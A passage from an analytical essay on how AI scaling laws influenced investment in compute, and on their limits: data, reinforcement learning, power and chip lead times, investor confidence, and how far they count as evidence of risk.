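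This is a clear case of a forecast leading to investment, but it accounts for little of the money spent on chips. A fund that buys existing shares pays the previous shareholder, not the company. The purchase can still help the company indirectly by raising the share price, so that the company raises more money from each new share it issues. Even if all $5.5 billion had gone directly to data centres, it would have been a little over 1 percent of what the four largest technology companies invested in 2025.

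### Altman's argument for exponential investment

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the economic argument in *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025. He made three claims:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and developers can keep buying "continuous and predictable gains".
2. The cost of using AI at a given level falls about tenfold every year, and lower prices lead to much more use.
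3. The social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps.

He concluded that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

The first claim comes from scaling laws, though it replaces loss with intelligence, which the laws do not measure. It is also a weak argument for investing. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each further step costs ten times as much as the one before. Suppose each step makes AI five times more valuable. Value then rises more slowly than cost, and every step is a worse investment than the last. For investment to keep growing, each step has to multiply value by at least about ten, and the third claim implies that it eventually will:

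| Resources | Steps of intelligence | Value if every step multiplies it by 5 | Value per unit of resources | Value if the steps multiply it by 5, 10, 20 and 40 | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 25 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 125 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 625 | 0.06 | 40,000 | 4 |

The scaling law is the same in both cases, but investors would lose interest in one and become keener in the other, depending entirely on what people do with the models. In terms of the feedback loop described earlier, the law gives the fall in loss. Altman's third claim is that earnings respond strongly enough to keep the loop growing, but he offered no measurement to support it.

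Value to society also may not reach investors. Altman himself compared AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people seldom think about the companies that make it. If AI follows that pattern, the third claim could be true and developers could still struggle to earn back what they spend.

### A predictable purchase

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained why scaling appeals to companies. The recipe was to get more data and more compute, which he said companies love because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He said they find research harder to fund because they have to hire people and hope that someone comes up with something.

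Suppose a company funds ten research teams, each with a 10 percent chance of a useful discovery. There is a 35 percent chance that all ten fail. If the company spends the same money on a larger training run, it can estimate the model's final loss beforehand and will probably come close. A finance department can approve the second plan without understanding the research. The technical risk is low, but the model may reach the predicted loss and still fail to attract customers.

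Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, though he was unsure of the exact dates. According to his emails, he was already trying to scale in 2017. The two accounts are compatible if the scaling laws mainly spread the idea beyond one small laboratory, whose leaders wanted exponential spending in 2017. Sutskever said that after 2020 "suddenly everyone realized we should scale."

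Sutskever credited this change to scaling laws and GPT-3 together, so the laws' effect is hard to isolate. Many executives who never looked at a graph of loss could see that GPT-3 wrote better than earlier programs. But the laws influenced GPT-3's size, so they indirectly caused part of its effect on investors. Sutskever also had a commercial reason to emphasise the contrast, because by then he was running a company he described as devoted to research.

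### The amounts

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is about a 1,700-fold increase in nine years, or 2.3-fold a year on average. The 2026 figure is five times what Sutskever had thought all the hardware for AGI would cost. OpenAI aims to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*.

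These figures include the compute OpenAI uses to serve customers, so they overstate what it spends on making better models. Brockman gave only the two end points, so it is impossible to tell from them whether spending grew faster after January 2020.

Most of the data centres belong to larger companies. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, by the count of Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Capital investment means spending on things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. The quarter's total was equal to 84 percent of what the four invested in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. The Financial Times put their total for 2025 at about $410 billion. Their plans for 2026 have risen since January:

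| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January | Planned for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Other counts are slightly lower because they treat Amazon's leases differently. The Financial Times counted $207 billion for the same quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Not all of the money goes to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent that quarter.

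### Revenue

The simplest alternative explanation is that customers are paying for AI and companies are building the capacity to serve them. Sales are growing quickly at cloud companies, which rent computing power to other businesses. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48 percent. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had more demand than it could supply.

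Executives also point to expected sales growth. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and called this a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Fitzgerald counts how often each company's executives say "superintelligence" on these investor calls, and at Amazon and Google the number was zero. Executives naturally talk to shareholders about sales, so not mentioning superintelligence is weak evidence about what they believe. Still, their case to investors is very different from Anthropic's 2023 pitch.

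Revenue cannot explain the early spending, because OpenAI was planning exponential growth when it had almost nothing to sell. Even now, spending runs well ahead of sales. *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念*, a Chinese report by Xu (许) on the mid-2026 earnings season, puts AI revenue at over $25 billion a year for AWS and $37 billion for Azure. Amazon and Microsoft plan to invest $390 billion between them this year. If everything they bought lasted about six years, as Google expects its servers to, this year's purchases alone would depreciate by $65 billion a year. Their AI revenue of about $62 billion would not quite cover that, even before electricity and staff. They must therefore be building for customers they expect to have later.

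Some of those future customers have already signed contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a combined backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, more than double that of a year earlier. But Xu notes that the cloud companies' customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors give a developer $10 billion because they expect scaling to continue, and the developer spends it on cloud computing, the cloud company records $10 billion of revenue. It can then justify a new data centre by customer demand, even though that demand came from belief in scaling. So revenue and scaling laws are not fully separate explanations for the spending.

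Meta has no public cloud business through which to rent out its computers, as International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* points out, yet it plans to invest $135–145 billion in 2026. Demand from cloud customers cannot explain this spending, so at least one of the four has other reasons. Meta uses AI to choose what its users see and to target advertisements, which may pay for a good part of the investment. It expects its own AI model, Muse, to become profitable only after further large improvements in efficiency.

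### Competition

Fear of rivals also came before scaling laws. In his July 2017 plan, Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's had 15,000–20,000, and he wanted OpenAI to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage." Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that the founders were looking for ways to raise enough money to compete with Google and other commercial rivals.

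Companies can race without a scaling law, as the makers of memory chips did in the late 1970s. But a law changes how a developer reacts when a rival builds a larger cluster. A developer that knows how compute affects performance can estimate the rival's result before training begins, which gives it a reason to order more chips immediately. Without that knowledge, it can wait to see how well the rival's model performs. The law therefore makes competition more expensive, especially among companies that believe it.

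The same reasoning applies to companies whose managers doubt the law. They may think scaling will soon stop being worthwhile and still match their rivals' spending, because falling behind would be costly if they were wrong. Outsiders can't distinguish them from managers who believe the law.

### Cheaper chips and the supply of capital

By Epoch AI's figures, better chips explain roughly a quarter of the recent growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. They may also contribute indirectly by lowering the price of AI, which leads customers to use more of it. Altman cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, although better software accounts for some of that fall.

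In 2026, however, some prices rose. Xu reports that Amazon raised its spending plan for the year by $20 billion, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, and that Microsoft expected higher chip prices to add $25 billion to its costs. Together these increases equal about 6 percent of the four companies' planned spending. Part of the growth in investment therefore reflects higher prices rather than more compute.

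Cheap capital is a less convincing explanation for the recent boom. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5 percent during 2022 and 2023, just before AI investment took off. The largest companies also paid mostly from their own earnings. A Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* covers the same four companies plus Oracle, which builds data centres for AI developers. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending reached $556.9 billion, exceeding the $542.9 billion their businesses generated for the first time since 2011. They cut purchases of their own shares by 83 percent, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion.

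These companies had the cash to invest, but they could have returned it to shareholders. Many investors would now prefer that. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, but the company still expects to invest significantly more in 2027. In Bank of America's November survey, reported in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, only 16 percent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending. If shareholders' belief in scaling were driving the investment, their doubts should already have slowed it. Executives' own expectations and their companies' contracts with customers and suppliers seem to matter more. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, which it presumably cannot easily cancel.

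AI start-ups depend more on investors' beliefs than Google does, because they have no older business, such as advertising, to cover their costs. An argument that makes returns look predictable therefore helps them more.

### State backing

Governments influenced OpenAI's early plans more as rivals than as funders. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage path for OpenAI: a non-profit, then a for-profit company from 2018, and finally a "government project", with question marks in place of a date.

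The large American sums since then have come mainly from company earnings, private investors and lenders. Governments can still help by approving power plants, limiting rivals' access to chips or buying AI services, which may make companies more willing to invest. But government help is a poor explanation for the start of the boom, when OpenAI was asking Musk and other private donors for money.

### What would have happened without the laws?

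If scaling laws made no difference, compute should have grown at about the same rate before and after January 2020, and the available figures suggest that it roughly did. Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth for frontier language models since 2020 is only slightly above its estimate for the whole period since 2010, and *AI and Compute* reports faster growth before 2018 than either. The comparison is rough because these analyses select different models, but it shows no sign of a sharp acceleration when the laws appeared.

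Scaling laws could have affected spending even though it grew steadily, because each year's growth was harder to pay for than the last. A company can raise a training budget from $10,000 to $100,000 without asking anyone outside. Going from $100 million to $1 billion requires investors or a board of directors, who want to know what they will get. Without the laws, growth might have slowed at that point, so the laws could have kept the trend going without making it steeper.

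In 2017, Google had over a hundred times as many GPUs as OpenAI, by Sutskever's estimate. Yet OpenAI was the first to build a language model on the scale of GPT-3, in 2020, a few months after publishing the scaling law. This suggests that money, chips and competition were not enough to produce such a model, and that belief in scale also mattered. The comparison does not separate the law's effect from that of Sutskever's earlier belief in scale, which might have led OpenAI to build GPT-3 anyway, perhaps later or at a smaller size.

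The laws most clearly affected how developers divided their compute. When the recipe changed in 2022, developers moved towards smaller models trained on more text, which a general belief in bigger computers would not have led them to do. Since developers act on the details of scaling laws, it is plausible that they also use the laws to set budgets.

Even a small effect on growth could account for much of the money. Take OpenAI's average growth of 2.3-fold a year, and suppose for simplicity that it was constant. The company would then have spent about $360 million on compute in 2020. The next table shows its spending in 2026 if growth after 2020 had been slower without the laws:

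| Annual growth from 2020 without the laws | Spending in 2026 | Share of the actual $50 billion due to the laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | $50 billion | none |
| 2.0× | $23 billion | 54% |
| 1.8× | $12 billion | 76% |
| 1.5× | $4 billion | 92% |

If spending had doubled each year instead of growing 2.3-fold, the difference would be hard to see in noisy data from a handful of companies, but after six years spending would have been less than half as high. The lack of a visible jump in 2020 is therefore consistent with the laws having had either no effect or a very large one.

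The 2017 emails make the largest estimates of the laws' effect unlikely. OpenAI's leaders already wanted exponential spending, had a rival to catch, and later had a product people would pay for. An estimate of zero is also unlikely, because developers followed each recipe closely and predictable results are useful to anyone asking for a billion dollars. The laws probably added most to spending between 2020 and 2023, when developers needed far more money than their customers could provide. Since then, revenue and competition have been stronger direct causes, although part of that revenue comes from developers who are still buying compute because of the laws.

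## What happens when the recipe stops paying?

A developer can follow a scaling law, reach the predicted loss, and still have a model that isn't worth selling. This seems to have happened to OpenAI with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 and later discontinued. Shortages of text, electricity or chips could also make training the next, larger model too slow or too expensive. Investors who believe in scaling can fund efforts to ease these shortages, but chip factories still take years to build.

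### GPT-4.5

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

The extra compute seems to have had roughly the expected effect. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models released within eight months in 2024. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so the differences between the models mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5 used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its benchmark scores rose at least as much as the curve implied. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI also had nearly two years to improve its methods between the two models. If those methods improved as fast as they did elsewhere, GPT-4.5 should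 have scored clearly above the curve.

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, two points above the trend for models without reasoning, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks earlier. GPT-4.5 was also 15 times as expensive as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as expensive for output, at $75 and $150 per million tokens, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Altman said at the launch that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips it needed to run the model, and *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that the shortage might affect whether outside developers could keep using GPT-4.5.

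Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, gives another reason in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. He believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic model as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it scored only 134.3 on the index. GPT-4.5 was therefore better on average but possibly worse at coding, which many customers pay for.

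The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites GPT-4.5 as a sign that technical gains in line with scaling laws may not bring proportionate economic value. The case supports this claim, but by then OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its models: training them to reason. Without reasoning models, customers might have paid more for GPT-4.5.

### Lower loss and what customers pay for

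Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show why the same fall in loss can be worth a lot to one customer and little to another. Suppose a task takes *T* tokens and a single wrong token spoils it. If *L* is the loss above the floor, the model gets each token right with a probability of about *e*^(−*L*), so

$$\text{chance of success} = e^{-LT}$$

When errors are rare, the error rate is close to *LT*, so halving it requires halving *L*. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 times the compute, which is consistent with the constants DeepMind published in 2022. With the corrected constants, it takes about 49 times the compute.

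Take a model that starts with an *L* of 0.001:

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Success on a 1,000-token task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 690 tokens |
| 49 | 61% | 1,390 tokens |
| 2,400 | 78% | 2,770 tokens |
| 118,000 | 88% | 5,550 tokens |

A customer who only needs the 1,000-token task sees gains of 24, 17 and then 10 percentage points, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible task sees its length double every time. The model is unrealistic because real systems can notice and correct their mistakes, but it shows that diminishing returns depend partly on what a customer wants.

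Whether a better model is worth using also depends on its price. Suppose a company earns 10 cents from each correct answer. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and costs 1 cent per answer earns the company an average of 7 cents per answer after that cost. A model that is right 85 percent of the time but costs 10 cents per answer loses it an average of 1.5 cents. If each wrong answer also costs the company $10 to fix, the better model saves an average of 50 cents per answer on errors for 9 cents of extra cost. A developer can't use scaling laws to predict how many customers have errors that expensive.

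### The supply of text

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and note that developers already train on datasets approaching that size. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text to train a model with 500 billion parameters, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, the amount of text needed to follow the 2022 recipe grows 2.2-fold a year.

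A developer who runs out of text can still enlarge the model. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what that would achieve, although it extrapolates far beyond the runs behind it:

| Budget | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.5 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.078 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, following the recipe | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 0.034 |
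| 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with no new text | 50 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.045 |
| Unlimited, with no new text | unlimited | 10 trillion | 0.037 |

With a hundred times the compute and no new text, the developer still gets about three-quarters of the improvement. But the model is ten times larger than it would be under the recipe and costs about ten times as much to run. Even an unlimited budget can't bring the loss below 0.037. The shortage of text therefore raises running costs long before it stops the loss from falling.

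Developers can look for other data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video could supply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, at least a hundred times the stock of text. But a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers would need new techniques for models to learn much from it. Models can also write training text for other models. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In other fields, where answers are harder to check, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

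According to Weights & Biases, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that data had replaced compute as the limit on the best models they could produce. This is consistent with Altman's complaint about the shortage of GPUs, because OpenAI could have enough chips to train a model but too few to run it for everyone who wanted it.

### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of text because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. It was also far cheaper at first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers had typically used a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on all later stages. Around September 2024, new techniques let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer who might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million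 on later stages could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on the rest.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on large models are slow and Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably with less compute than GPT-4.5.

The trained models also use more compute when they answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes an example in which reinforcement learning let a model reason productively for about 30 times as long. Most of the improvement came from the longer reasoning, and a smaller part came from better reasoning of the same length. Training cost only about 1 percent more, but each answer cost around 30 times as much, and the developer pays for training once but for answers every time somebody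 asks a question.

The low cost of the new training could not last. Suppose pre-training costs 1 unit and the developer repeatedly spends ten times more on reinforcement learning:

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025. Epoch AI had warned that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every few months and would soon have to slow to the growth rate of total training compute, which it estimated at about fourfold a year.

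### Has pre-training given out?

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that pre-training would eventually run out because "the data is very clearly finite". He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, but he granted that Google appeared to have found a way to get more out of pre-training.

Ord went further in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, writing that the growth of pre-training had stalled and arguing that reinforcement learning could not replace it for long. His evidence begins with two graphs of o1's results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times the compute per answer, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times the reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times the reinforcement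 learning. A later graph for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared this with pre-training, which had grown about a hundredfold between successive GPT generations. Two earlier estimates put the equivalent increase in compute per answer at about a thousandfold. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as compute per answer, he concluded that it would have to grow a millionfold to match one generation. He calculated that such an increase, starting from Grok 4, would use five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

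Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but doubts Ord's numbers. Ord read the slopes from a few points on the o1 graphs, and OpenAI had removed the figures from their horizontal axes. In one comparison of training methods, the better method improved more than twice as fast with compute. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost.

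The cost of long answers also falls. Scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models. Ord's objection therefore applies most strongly to the newest and most difficult uses, whose first customers pay before the cost falls.

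Results since then count against an early slowdown. The record on the Capabilities Index rose 12 points in eight months, from 150.3 in October 2025, when Ord wrote, to 162.5 in June 2026. The trend of 14 points a year implies a rise of about 9. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more compute per answer, set several of the records, so Ord could attribute part of the rise to the extra compute. But the standard models also improved by about 12 points a year, from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.7 for GPT-5.5 the following April.

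The index can't show whether pre-training has stopped producing gains, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The line for models without reasoning, which rose by 6 points a year, therefore ends in February 2025. The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, several months before o1, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain it.

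Developers still invest in pre-training. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more pre-training compute continued to improve models. In September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the product of large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that pre-training stopped being the cheapest way to improve a model for a year or two, and developers returned to it as the cheaper methods began to yield less.

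### Power, chips and construction time

At the current rate of growth, Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre would use about 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta's planned Louisiana site should exceed 2. Bengio and colleagues think American power projects could support runs of about 10 gigawatts, enough for much of the range but not the top. They also think chip production could allow a run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, ten times more than the trend requires. An Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind also found that the physical limits can be overcome.

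These estimates assume that investment continues and that suppliers have time to add capacity. Memory-chip prices rose in 2026, so each dollar already buys less compute. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so high prices can last for some time.

Epoch AI argues that waiting times will slow the growth of compute even if nothing runs out. The larger the investment, the slower the thing a developer has to wait for:

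| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

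According to this argument, investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once because they don't know whether they will earn it back. They will fund perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait to see what the resulting models earn before deciding again. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push that to about 2035. Adding the extra wait only once would delay the date by less than two years, so most of the delay comes from assuming that the waits accumulate from round to round.

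That assumption is uncertain, and so is the length of each wait. Epoch AI writes that the increase might be four months per tenfold step "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate is a year. Builders can sometimes go much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the normal one to two years.

Spending in 2026 does not yet show the slowdown. Epoch AI put OpenAI's annual compute spending at about $13 billion in mid-2025. At 2.2-fold annual growth, it would have reached $29 billion a year later, but the company expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. The four largest technology companies also sharply raised their capital spending, and they are ordering each round before they see the results of the last, as Google's purchase commitments show. However, some of the money paid for more expensive chips, and much of it went to buildings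 that will open later. Delays in building power plants or chip factories could therefore slow compute growth in 2027 or 2028, even though spending rose quickly in 2026.

### One trend or several?

Developers first increased the compute they used for pre-training, then for reinforcement learning, and then to generate each answer. Sutskever said of the increase in reinforcement learning, "I wouldn't even call it scaling", because the question had become whether developers were using their compute productively. In the same conversation, Patel said he knew of no relation for the new methods as clean as the one between compute and loss.

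Whether the old trend continued depends on the measure. Each GPT model had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. It used less, and by that measure the trend ended with its release in August 2025. The largest training runs across all developers kept growing about fivefold a year, but they no longer produced the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

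An enthusiast can always find a measure that is still rising, much as the chip industry could by changing what Moore's law referred to. The spending forms one trend, since the same companies are buying more of the same kinds of chips for the same purpose. But the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws cover only pre-training, so a developer can't use their success to justify spending on reinforcement learning, which has its own scaling curves and a much shorter record.

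Each claim therefore needs its own test, preferably one chosen beforehand:

- The scaling law would fail if large runs with the same design and quality of data repeatedly ended with a higher loss than the small runs predicted, and engineers could find no fault.
- The compute trend would fail if the largest runs grew only twofold a year for several years, even if every one of them landed on the predicted curve.
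- The capability trend would fail if the index fell back to its old rate of 6 points a year. The lower edge of Epoch AI's prediction interval for the start of 2027 is about 4 points below the trend, so a record on the trend line would take roughly six months to fall out of the interval. Chance alone would put about one new record in twenty below it.

### A loss of confidence

Bengio and colleagues describe a scenario for 2030 in which progress slows partly because investors see lower returns. They consider doubt about future investment a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are hard to predict.

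Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on training, with $4 billion from customers and $6 billion from investors. The investors lose confidence and leave. Chips now provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, so the remaining $4 billion buys as much as $6 billion did the year before, and the next model gets 40 percent less training compute than the last. If the developer uses the same methods, the new model's prediction loss will be slightly higher, as the scaling law predicts. Better methods could still produce a better model, since a threefold gain in efficiency would more than make up for the lost compute. But progress would be slower than investors had come to expect, and those who left would feel they had been right.

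In the earlier feedback model, such a fall corrects itself if earnings respond weakly to compute and gets worse if they respond strongly. The largest technology companies could cushion it at first with earnings from their other businesses. A false alarm could also do lasting damage. If chip makers cancelled a factory and demand returned two years later, developers would wait another four or five years for the chips.

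## Does the feedback weaken scaling laws as evidence of risk?

Investors can slow the growth of compute by losing confidence, so anyone who cites rising AI curves as a warning is partly citing what investors believe. This weakens some parts of the warning more than others. An argument from scaling to danger combines three claims:

- Training with more compute makes models more capable.
- Developers will keep using more compute.
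- More capable models are more dangerous.

Suppose someone thinks the claim about capability is 95 percent likely to be true. If it is true, they think continued growth is 70 percent likely, and if both hold, they think danger is 50 percent likely. The probability that all three hold is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 33 percent. If they decide that growth depends heavily on investors' moods and lower its probability to 50 percent, the result falls to about 24 percent. The numbers are invented and cover only this route to danger, since better methods could also make models dangerous without more compute.

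### Does more compute make models more capable?

One reason to doubt the evidence is that the developers who benefit from the curves also choose what to measure. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, distinguish a model's quality for the people who use it, which is hard to observe, from the metric that researchers use in its place. They write that metrics "do not simply reflect the world, but they shape it". Some teachers teach to the test when schools judge them by test scores, and an AI developer can similarly train a model on questions like those in a benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier research showing that training on test tasks can make scores look more predictable. Developers have less room to improve loss this way, as long as they keep the test text out of training.

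Diaz and Madaio's main argument is about differences between people rather than gaming. As a model reaches more communities, its answers are judged by more standards, some of which conflict. A single metric can then rise while the model gets worse for some of its users. This is a serious objection to the claim that scale improves models for everyone. It is a weaker objection to the argument for risk, because a model that has become worse for many people could still be very useful to one person who wants to do harm.

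The choice of metric can also make progress look sudden. Rylan Schaeffer, a computer scientist, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the "mirage of emergent abilities" exists only because of the metric researchers chose. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent accuracy per step, it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Scores for single steps therefore improve steadily, while scores for whole problems stay near zero and then jump. Both measure real improvement, but for many dangerous tasks the all-or-nothing score may be more relevant, since an attack that fails at the last step usually does no damage.

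Published results also give a selective picture. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers often leave out details needed to repeat the work. If ten developers make forecasts and only the five who were right publish, readers see a perfect record.

The developers' results also don't amount to many separate tests. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, complains that "everybody knows basically the same recipe". The companies train similar kinds of program on overlapping collections of text from the internet. If all of them find that loss falls smoothly, they have shown that this recipe works for several companies. They have learned much less about whether it will keep working at a scale nobody has tried, because a weakness in the shared design would affect all of them at once.

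### Scaling as an experiment

A good reply to these doubts is that researchers choose the compute, train the model and measure the resulting loss, rather than only watching compute and loss change together over the years.

Philosophers call this kind of change an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines an intervention as an "appropriately exogenous causal process", which need not involve human action. Roughly, exogenous means that whatever sets the cause doesn't also affect the outcome by some other path. A developer may train a larger model only because they believe in scaling, and the experiment is still sound if that belief affects the loss only through the compute.

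Comparing released models is a much weaker test. Newer models usually have more compute, but they also have better data and methods. Suppose one model uses ten times the compute of another and a method that is three times as efficient. At an exponent of 0.05, its loss will be 16 percent lower, but the extra compute alone would lower it by only 11 percent. An observer who credits the whole drop to compute will overestimate its effect. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that nobody can rule out such confounding from observational data without an experiment or prior knowledge of how the data arose. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses existing models to avoid the cost of training new ones, but it cannot fit an ordinary compute law to them because model families differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute.

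Scaling experiments have a weakness of their own. A doctor who knows which patients received the new drug may treat them more attentively, and a researcher who expects large models to do well may likewise take more care with them. A poor choice of settings, such as the learning rate, raises the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much this matters on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They varied the number of combinations of settings they tried at each size:

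| Combinations tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A visible law that forecasts poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

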